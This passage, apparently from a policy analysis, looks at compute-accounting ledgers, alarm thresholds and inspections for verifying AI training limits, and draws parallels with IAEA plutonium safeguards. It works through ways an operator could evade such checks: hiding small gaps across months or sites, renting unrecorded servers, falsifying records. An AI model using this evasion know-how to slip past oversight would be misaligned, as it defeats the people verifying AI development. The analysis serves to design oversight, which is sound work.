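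Shavit partly answers the problem of tampering, but not the problem of manufacture. He accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could find. Inspectors wouldn't need to find damage on every chip, because one damaged chip from a large training run would be enough to raise suspicion.

### Why self-reporting chips still need a complete list

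All of this assumes that the inspector knows which chips to choose from. Shavit says that the inspector needs to know which chips the operator owns and that there are no secret stockpiles. If her list omitted the 30 unregistered nodes, she would never inspect their 240 accelerators, even if they held snapshots of an undeclared training run, just as she would miss them if she sampled servers from Slurm's list. Reports sent over a network have the same gap, because she can notice that a chip's report is missing only if she knows that the chip exists.

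Shavit's list, like the chip registries that others have proposed, would begin at the factory. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next company received it, and the loss of many chips at once would lead to an investigation. This list, too, would miss chips sold before it began, many of which lack the security features that Shavit's logging requires. Because of these older chips, his system could reliably detect only training runs above a certain size.

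Inspectors using boundary taps would need a complete list of buildings, but not of the chips inside them, because any accelerator behind the taps has to use the same cables.

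## How large an unexplained remainder should raise an alarm?

The ledger for the example month ends with 212,800 unexplained accelerator-hours, about 3 percent of the cluster's capacity. Whether this should worry an inspector depends on what someone could do with that much compute. Scher and Thiergart want an operator to show that too few unverified hours remain to carry out a violation. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, the inspector has to work out how large a run the unexplained hours would allow.

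### From hours to operations

Proposed limits usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose each accelerator in the example cluster has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses 40 percent of it. One accelerator-hour then supplies

10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The remainder of 212,800 accelerator-hours supplies 3.1 × 10²³ operations. If the agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ operations, an operator that hid this many hours every month would need about 33 months to exceed the limit. An operator that hid the same percentage of a larger fleet's hours could exceed it much sooner.

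| Accelerators | Remainder per month, at the same share | Operations per month | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Monthly share that would reach 10²⁵ in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 212,800 hours | 3.1 × 10²³ | 33 months | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2,128,000 hours | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 months | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 21,280,000 hours | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 0.08% |

A fixed percentage limit allows more hidden work as fleets grow. An inspector would do better to set the limit in computing operations, convert it to accelerator-hours, and divide those hours among all the operator's clusters.

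The conversion also depends on efficiency. At 60 percent of peak, the operator in the first row would need 22 months instead of 33, and chips twice as fast would halve that time. The inspector should therefore assume a high efficiency and recalculate the limit when the hardware changes.

### Violations that need far less compute

A limit of 10²⁵ operations is only one possibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which set numerical limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would each set the limit at 10²⁷. The strictest limits come from a draft agreement that Scher wrote with other colleagues in 2025, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and begin monitoring at 10²². It sets a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training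 (further training of an existing model).

| Limit | Accelerator-hours needed | Time at 212,800 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²², monitoring begins | 6,900 | 1 day |
| 10²³, ban on post-training | 69,400 | 10 days |
| 10²⁴, lowest ban on training | 694,000 | 3.3 months |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 33 months |
| 10²⁷, highest ban on training | 694 million | 272 years |

A remainder that is harmless under one agreement could therefore hide several violations a month under another. The post-training limit is especially hard to enforce with a ledger, because 69,400 hours is less than 1 percent of the example cluster's monthly total.

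The limits will probably have to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a limit has to come down to keep covering it. Scher and Thiergart also expect substantial danger from post-training and from using existing models.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless argue that a falling limit doesn't by itself weaken control over known data centers, because inspectors monitor every chip individually. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same 3 percent gap goes from almost useless to ample as the limit falls. Their argument rests partly on the last resort of switching off any hardware that inspectors can't verify. That would work at any limit, but inspectors enforcing a low limit might have to do it often if the records were only accurate to within 3 percent.

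### Explaining the hours, or ruling out a violation

Scher and Thiergart call the operator's argument "non-trivial", especially when it relies on what they call affirmative claims, meaning claims that chips were doing some particular thing, such as training a declared model. Rerunning part of the training can confirm that the declared work took place, but not that nothing else ran during the same hours. Hidden work could pass for the repeated calculations that training often involves.

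A negative claim is a claim that the chips could not have taken part in a violation, whatever they were doing. For example, an operator could divide a cluster into pods of 128 accelerators, with fast connections inside each pod but very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry the text that users exchange with a model, but not the much larger updates that accelerators share when they train a model together.

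One such pod supplies at most 92,160 accelerator-hours a month, or 1.3 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of peak, so it would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. The inspector could conclude this without reading any code or knowing how any of the hours were used, but she would need inspections and cameras to make sure that nobody added a faster cable.

This works better for some clusters than for others. The operator couldn't use the pods for its own large training runs, and Scher and Thiergart note that the connections might be too slow for images and video. New methods of training over slow connections could also get around the restriction. Even an isolated pod could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in about 23 days, so a strict agreement would still need the ledger.

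### How nuclear inspectors decide what is missing

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. As Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, the plant's operator regularly draws up a material balance. The difference between the records and the physical inventory is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

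MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700 and ships 650. It should have 450 left. If the inventory finds only 444, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kilograms. Someone may have stolen the plutonium, but it may also have stuck to the equipment or gone into waste that is hard to measure, or the measurements may have been slightly wrong.

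The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The agency's advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting such a loss, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time.

Whether inspectors can achieve this depends on the measurement error. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) gives a formula for the smallest loss that they can expect to detect:

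E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories, and δ is the measurement uncertainty as a fraction of that amount. Their product is the standard deviation of the MUF when no plutonium has been diverted. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, or 3.29 in total.

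For a plant that processes 800 metric tons of fuel a year, with an uncertainty of 1 percent and one inventory a year, E is 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. This implies a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms and an alarm level of about 123 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent chance when nothing was taken. Inspectors could lower the alarm level until they had a 95 percent chance of catching the theft, but then the alarm would go off in about 94 out of 100 years in which nothing was taken.

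Kuperman and colleagues warn that with so many false alarms, operators may start to ignore alarms or even switch off the detection systems. Lyman thinks the IAEA has been too reluctant to accept false alarms, and compares them to the inconvenience people tolerate at airport security. But no choice of alarm level can make up for a measurement error nearly ten times the amount inspectors are looking for.

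The IAEA responded by adopting a looser goal, based on what its measurements could detect. According to Lyman, it has apparently since dropped that goal too. An AI inspector could make a similar mistake by accepting a 3 percent remainder because that is the smallest the records can detect. The limit should depend on how much compute a violation requires, and if the records aren't accurate enough to enforce it, the inspector needs better records or an additional check.

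Even the 8-kilogram figure is disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a small bomb might need only 1 to 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. Agreeing on the size of the smallest dangerous training run will be at least as hard.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

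In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant in Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities.

Strictly speaking, the 206 kilograms was a "shipper/receiver difference" rather than MUF. It was the total difference, up to September 2002, between the amount of plutonium that power stations had calculated was in their used fuel and the amount the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. Japan's science ministry, MEXT, defines "shipper/receiver difference" in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting. MEXT attributed the 206 kilograms partly to errors in the power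 stations' calculations and partly to losses before the plant's measurement.

In April 2003, the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms. Lyman gives the breakdown.

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into another element, americium | 29 kg |
| Stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Remaining discrepancy | 59 kg |
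| Total | 206 kg |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the plant had extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium in all. The discrepancy therefore fell from about 3 percent of that amount to a little under 1 percent, but the remaining 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities.

The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, so the largest correction may have been based on measurements. Lyman found it unclear how Japan could have reached such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. His doubt seems reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole plutonium.

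An operator could shrink the ledger's unexplained remainder by saying after the fact that the 30 unregistered nodes had been in testing. The inspector should accept this only if the delivery notes and test results date from the time of the tests.

### Why compute is different from plutonium

Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so inspectors can look for it. At a separate plant in Tokai that made plutonium fuel, the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. Lyman reports that the operator spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install new equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms. Inspectors can't recover missing accelerator-hours this way. They can count how many chips there are now, but if nobody recorded what a chip was doing last March, they may never find out.

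On the other hand, a stolen kilogram of plutonium remains useful to the thief, while an unexplained hour may have produced nothing. The 30 unregistered nodes might have been switched off. Even if they were training a model, the operator would benefit only if it kept the results. The remainder is therefore an upper limit on the hidden work done in the unexplained hours.

Compute is also easier to count than plutonium. An inspector can count accelerators exactly, and most of the ledger's errors come from missing or faulty records, which an operator can fix. Plutonium has to be measured physically, and those measurements have been slow to improve. Kuperman and colleagues report that the expected uncertainty at reprocessing plants was 1 percent in 1990 and still 1 percent in 2001. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, whereas a program could update the compute ledger every day.

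This advantage disappears if the inspector relies on physical measurements instead of records. If the inspector has power readings but does not rerun the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide at most 0.41 to 1.16 times a machine's capacity. If the same range applied to the example cluster, the operator could hide between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations a month, enough to break a limit of 10²⁵ every month.

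### Choosing an alarm level for the ledger

To set an alarm level, the inspector first needs to know how large the remainder is at honest sites. Suppose she studies clusters of the same size that she trusts, and finds an average of 60,000 unexplained hours a month with a standard deviation of 30,000. She wants to catch a post-training run of 10²³ operations, which takes 69,400 hours. If the remainders follow a normal distribution, her choices look like this:

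| Alarm if the remainder exceeds | False alarms in honest months | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 98,400 hours | 10% | 85% |
| 109,300 hours | 5% | 75% |
| 129,800 hours | 1% | 50% |
| 150,000 hours | 0.1% | 25% |

The last row puts the alarm three standard deviations above the average, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as the usual alarm level for MUF. With 100 honest clusters, this level would cause about one false alarm every seven months, compared with five a month for the second row. But it would miss the post-training run three times out of four.

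The actual remainder of 212,800 hours would set off the alarm in every row. A run of 10²⁴ operations would almost certainly do the same if the operator completed it within one month. To detect smaller violations without more false alarms, the inspector would have to reduce the variation between honest months. If better records halved the standard deviation to 15,000 hours, an alarm level that gives 1 percent false alarms would catch 99 percent of the post-training runs instead of half.

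The table assumes a normal distribution, which real remainders may not follow. Most months might have only small errors, with an occasional huge one when a database crashes. The inspector would then get more large false alarms than the table predicts, so she should check the alarm level against many months of real records.

### Small gaps that add up

An operator could stay below the monthly alarm level by spreading hidden work over many months. If it hid 20,000 accelerator-hours a month, the total after a year would be 240,000, enough for 3.5 × 10²³ operations, which is more than three times the post-training limit.

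With the alarm at 109,300 hours, each month has only a 16 percent chance of exposing the hidden work. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one alarm rises to 88 percent, but an honest operator would also have a 46 percent chance of at least one. A single test of the yearly total works better. It would detect the hidden work 75 percent of the time, and an honest operator would have only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The hidden work grows twelvefold over the year, but the standard deviation of the total is only about 3.5 times the monthly one, because errors that are independent from month to month partly cancel.

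The inspector would want both tests, because she can't wait a year to notice a large violation. The IAEA similarly aims to detect an abrupt diversion of plutonium within a month, and a gradual one within a year of its start.

Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel. If the 30 unregistered nodes stayed out of Slurm for a year, they would add 2,073,600 hours to the remainder, even if nobody ever switched them on. An inspector might be tempted to treat such a gap as normal and subtract it every month.

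That would be risky. In the alarm table, she allows for an average of 60,000 unexplained hours a month. An operator that quietly fixed its records could run 60,000 hours of hidden work a month without changing the unexplained total. Over a year, this would supply 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to reach the threshold of the strictest proposed ban on training. She should therefore ask the operator to find and correct the cause of a recurring gap, and lower the allowance as the records improve.

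Gaps can also add up across sites. Twenty clusters with the example's remainder would have 4,256,000 unexplained hours a month in total. Together they could reach 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks, although each would need 33 months alone. Inspectors from different regulators might each consider their own cluster's gap too small to matter.

The sum overstates the danger if the operator can't use the hours together. A large training run needs many accelerators at the same time, with connections fast enough for the training method. Odd hours scattered over thousands of accelerators would be much less useful than a few hundred accelerators running all month. But Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to make small clusters more useful when combined. Some work, such as generating text to train another model, also needs little communication between accelerators. An inspector could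 start with the full sum as the worst case, then subtract any hours the operator can show could not have been combined, for instance because the accelerators were in isolated pods.

### What to do about an ambiguous remainder

Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly serious ways to respond to evidence that is unclear.

The inspector could begin by asking the operator to explain the 30 unregistered nodes and the 40,000 hours of activity on supposedly idle accelerators. If the operator proves that it spent two weeks testing the nodes, the remainder falls to 132,160 hours. Baker and colleagues note that arms control agreements have benefited from permanent commissions where experts from both sides settle such questions.

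If the answers aren't good enough, the inspector can investigate the suspicious nodes, people or dates more closely. She might check every server in one room instead of a sample, or interview everyone who had administrator access. This would be too expensive to do everywhere, but the prospect of it gives operators a reason to keep good records. The IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by having the plant take a new physical inventory, which is slow and costly.

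Inspectors could use more intrusive checks. Normally, they would learn only whether the declared work complied with the rules. With the operator's agreement, a check could reveal more detail, or more people could examine the declarations, starting with employees who already know the work. Eventually, the inspectors might read the code themselves, but this would give up the confidentiality the system was meant to protect.

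In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those machines, but it would have a high economic cost and would not affect a hidden cluster elsewhere.

An operator might commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. To deter this, the parties could impose a fraction of the full penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. Some honest operators would then be penalized for bad records, which may be acceptable if the penalty is small and they have already had a chance to fix those records.

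An operator can also stall. At the Tokai fuel plant, the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the plutonium inside, but the operator balked. According to Lyman, the dispute was still unresolved when the Nuclear Control Institute, a private group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994, and settling it took more than two years after that. A compute agreement could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each response. The deadlines would have to be short because NVIDIA's suppliers may delete their audit logs after 30 days. For the same reason, the inspector would also need the right to have relevant records preserved as soon as an alarm goes off.

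## Do the checks suit rival states as well as company audits?

The operator of the example cluster could be a company with an outside auditor, or a government that has promised a rival not to train certain models. The ledger would look the same in both cases, but a government has more control than a company over the people and documents behind the records, and can spend more on falsifying the records.

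| | Company with an outside auditor | State under inspection by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the records | The company, though suppliers, landlords and banks hold copies | The state, which can also give orders to suppliers, landlords and banks |
| Access | Potentially as broad as an employee's, for months at a time | Whatever the agreement allows |
| What a cheater can spend | Limited by investors, and by staff who can resign and talk | Intelligence services, custom hardware and secret sites |
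| Cost of being caught | Fines, lawsuits, prosecution of executives | Retaliation, or the end of the agreement |

An auditor who doubts a company's shipment records can ask the supplier for its copy. That copy is weaker evidence for an inspector from a rival state if the supplier answers to the government she is inspecting.

### Compute disclosures for companies

The most detailed plans for company audits come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Its researchers want AI companies to "pace" their work, meaning to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. As a first step, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports.

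The auditors would check that the compute they can see went to the uses the company claims, and rule out uses they can't see. These two tasks are close to what the IAEA calls correctness and completeness. Lifland argues that even rules that don't mention compute depend on the second. Suppose a company has to wait several months before using a new model for its own research. Auditors could examine every workload in the company's records and still miss the model because it is running on servers that the records omit. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

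A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explained how a company might produce such a report. The company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research would also include the code and data, with links to any AI agent that started the job and any agents or workloads the job started. An experiment that an agent launched by itself would therefore be traceable, provided the agent's work went through the logging system.

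For each customer request, the database would hold the customer's key, the model and the number of tokens. It would also hold a transcript, unless the customer has a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the company doesn't keep the content. An auditor could count the hours spent on those customers' requests but couldn't read them.

The company would count its different chips in a common unit and sort the work into "capabilities" research, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Dean and Larsen admit that this boundary is hard to define. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn more generally in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for writing accounting standards.

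Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. The table applies the shares in their example to the example cluster, which has 3,360,000 accelerator-hours in two weeks.

| Use | Share | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 2,150,400 |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 67,200 |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 638,400 |
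| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 134,400 |
| Other research | 4% | 134,400 |
| Idle | 7% | 235,200 |

The idle category covers hot spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. The 30 unregistered nodes would belong there if engineers had just installed them. But the company's idle figure would be evidence only if it had measured which accelerators were inactive. If it calculated the figure by subtraction, as Slurm does, any unlogged job would count as idle time. At 40 percent of peak, the 235,200 idle accelerator-hours could supply 3.4 × 10²³ operations, more than three times the strictest proposed limit on post-training.

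Each disclosure would also describe the methods, the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would describe perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute had gone to capabilities research, the chance that the sample would miss all of it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. But the sample would be drawn from the database, so it would never include unlogged work.

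To give false reports consequences, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Executives might then check their records more carefully before signing. Dean and Larsen still see a risk that executives will lie, or that staff will conspire without leadership knowing. They also worry that outside compute and misclassified research can distort a report without outright deception, so they want companies to state explicitly that they neither use outside compute nor misclassify research.

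### The 6 percent claim

Dean and Larsen don't consider their baseline method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat. A company that publishes its figures voluntarily gains little by adjusting them, but one that wants to spend 66 percent of its compute on capabilities and is allowed only 15 percent has much more to gain. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure.

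The 6 percent figure is a projection of what auditors could achieve and is best treated as a target for a trial. As of early December 2026, no company appeared to have gone through such an audit, so there was no observed error rate to compare it with. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

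In such a trial, a team inside the company could run a known amount of unlogged and mislabeled work, and the auditors could see how much of it they found. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts like this to defeat the checks. A good result would still cover only the methods the team had thought of.

If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, the checks may be accurate enough to enforce a cap. A company that reported using 15 percent of its compute on capabilities could be using 21 percent, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows but far below 66 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. A cap exceeded by this much should still produce some of that delay.

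The same 6 percent error would be much too large for checking a ban on big training runs. On the example cluster, it is 432,000 accelerator-hours a month, twice the ledger's unexplained remainder. On a fleet of a million accelerators, it is 43.2 million accelerator-hours a month, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations about every five days.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about verification between hostile states, similarly argues that knowing the shares of compute used for training and for serving models is not enough to catch covert development. It calls for evidence about each workload and measures against hidden workloads.

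### What cheating would cost

A company that wanted more compute than its records show could rent it from someone else, and an auditor who visited every building on the company's list would not see the rented servers. They might be in unlikely places. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* follows an executive who searches for spare capacity to rent out and who found AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop in rural America.

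But she might see the payments. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, which would cost the company about $21 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract also rose 60 percent in a year.

An ordinary financial audit might not catch a $21 million payment. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the filing the first "largely audited" look at the finances of a leading AI company. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or about $1.5 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The $21 million would be 1.4 percent of one month's spending.

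The filing also shows how much financial accounts differ from a compute ledger. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the compute bill, and estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. These are shares of dollars, not accelerator-hours, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of machines that all its teams share. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it also doesn't disclose how much it pays each of the big cloud companies. An auditor looking for rented accelerators would need the individual invoices for those payments.

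Invoices are less likely to expose a government, which can build its own site, pay for it from a secret budget, and order the contractors to keep quiet. A government may also have more to gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $200 million to a company and auditors have a 20 percent chance of catching it, any penalty above $1 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. But if a government believed that a short lead in AI would give it a permanent advantage over its rivals, it's hard to think of a penalty large enough to deter it.

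### Technical checks between states

Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They judged in July 2025 that a state could probably get around the technical methods until research made substantial progress.

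Their list of unsolved problems explains why. Nobody could yet prove from the data passing between accelerators that a cluster had run only the declared work. Inspectors also lacked a good way to predict a job's efficiency or power draw, and they needed tamper-evident server enclosures. The power experiments of 2026 began the measurements, but mostly on single accelerators.

The assessment hadn't changed much by December 2026. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) writes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. His survey is weak support because he says he isn't an expert and used AI heavily in his research. It does agree with the more detailed analysis by Baker and colleagues.

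Speed could matter as much as accuracy. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a future in which AI improves so fast that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation might be too long. It adds that a cheating state could use millions of expert-level AIs to search the verification system for weaknesses. The author claims no expertise in verification, and the scenario may never happen, but if it did, reports every two weeks would be too infrequent.

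A check that a state could defeat may still work well on a company. To falsify the ledger's utilization readings for a year, a company would need its administrators to keep cooperating, and any of them could leave for a competitor or tell a regulator.

### What employees could reveal

Employees can provide evidence about hardware that appears in no record. If the 30 unregistered nodes were missing from the asset database too, the technician who connected them would still remember. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, with precedents to learn from. They are less sure how well either would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

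The more people who know about a hidden cluster, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 18 percent with 10 people, 64 percent with 50, and 98 percent with 200. But if the operator chose its staff for loyalty and each had only a 0.2 percent chance of reporting, the figure for 50 people would fall to about 10 percent.

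A new secret site may need hundreds of people, but a single administrator might be able to run an unlogged job on a cluster that inspectors already know about. Employees are therefore much more likely to expose hidden clusters than unlogged jobs, so inspectors still need the ledger and physical measurements to detect those jobs.

Interviews don't require anyone to come forward. An inspector could ask several technicians separately which rooms they worked in last March, then compare their answers with each other and with the asset database. Baker and colleagues expect inconsistencies to be the main clue. Better lie detectors might help, but they warn that governments could abuse the technology.

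AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier post about American regulation, suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the penalties were harsh. It still favors adding auditors with access like a privileged employee's.

People will only talk to auditors if they think it's safe. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an auditor interviewing its staff the following week would have had a harder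 job.

A whistleblower in a state that has decided to cheat could face prison or worse. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without that state's permission, but their findings are harder for anyone else to check because publishing the evidence might expose a source.

### What complete records give away

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, explains that each inspection would have provided reassurance and a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

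The article uses this history to examine a possible agreement between the United States and China, under which both would declare any training run above a certain size. It cites research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to inspect than others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and serve one purpose. A tank for growing microbes could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who looks closely may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

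An AI cluster is as hard to move as a silo, but the same accelerators may serve customers in the morning and a military program at night. A complete job log would list both kinds of work. Over time, it would also reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, which facilities do secret work, and how quickly the country could repurpose its accelerators in a crisis. The records of failures and repairs would show how reliable those accelerators are.

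Providing better assurance therefore tends to require revealing more sensitive information. If the operator handed over delivery notes and test results to explain the 30 unregistered nodes, a rival's intelligence service could learn when new hardware arrives and how long it takes to put into use. The rival could also keep the documents and analyze them again years later with better AI.

Companies face a milder form of the problem, because a company can make its auditor sign a contract and sue her if she leaks. The database Dean and Larsen propose would still be worth more to a thief than Slurm's log, since it would hold code, data and many customers' conversations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing more about AI research are manageable. But they are referring to general technical findings and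 how far companies have automated their research, which are much less revealing than job logs. They also accept that some information should go only to the government.

### Checking records without reading them

Defenders of verification reply that the inspector doesn't have to see the records. The operator could deliver them to a secure room like the one proposed for checking network traffic, where trusted computers would calculate the remainder and release only the answer. For the example cluster, the rival might learn only whether each month's remainder was above or below 109,300 hours, instead of reading 20,000 job records.

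A War on the Rocks article calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is conjecture that anyone could achieve this for AI clusters against a determined state. Even a series of very brief answers may reveal something, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements.

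Checking records in the secure room also can't establish whether they are complete. The inspector still has to count the hardware herself or install meters, and either method reveals something about the site.

The method works best when the remainder is low. If it is too high, someone has to find out which nodes were busy and why, which means opening some of the records the room was meant to protect. The parties would need to agree in advance on who may look at those records and how much they may see.

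Limiting inspections to large-scale work, as Baker and colleagues propose, would also reduce exposure, because smaller projects would stay private. A state might also ask to exempt its military clusters. Such an exemption would leave its rival with no ledger for those clusters, and a banned training run could take place there if they were large enough.

### Pilots and rules by December 2026

OpenAI began a pilot of outside assessment on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI systems. Depending on the assessment, they may see models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

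The assessors are studying how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work, not whether logs account for every accelerator-hour, but some of the terms would matter in a compute audit. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under the same terms, an auditor who heard about unlogged servers from a technician couldn't publish the claim until the company confirmed it or the auditor found the servers.

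In another, more recent voluntary commitment, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House in September. After a meeting in early December, the White House said that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The source is *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes the White House statement. The auditor's stated subject is the security of the models, and the quoted passages don't mention compute.

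OpenAI has also suggested measuring the pace of AI by the perplexity of its models, which it has published over time, according to *AI #197*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it tracks the results of training instead of the hours spent. A company could publish the figure without revealing how it uses its clusters, but the figure would not cover a model that the company had kept secret.

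The American law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that if companies agree on a common cap, courts could treat the deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law may forbid. The firm thinks that companies may need the government's involvement, and possibly a new law to protect them. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of using advanced models internally. Fist and colleagues' summary of the bill doesn't mention any accounting of compute.

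The rule closest to the ledger's subject is an export rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16, covering overseas data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a license to ship chips to any such center that gives those companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The center must also answer questions about its customers, which would help an inspector find accelerators that a state uses but doesn't own. ChinaTalk estimates that these make up a fifth of China's supply.

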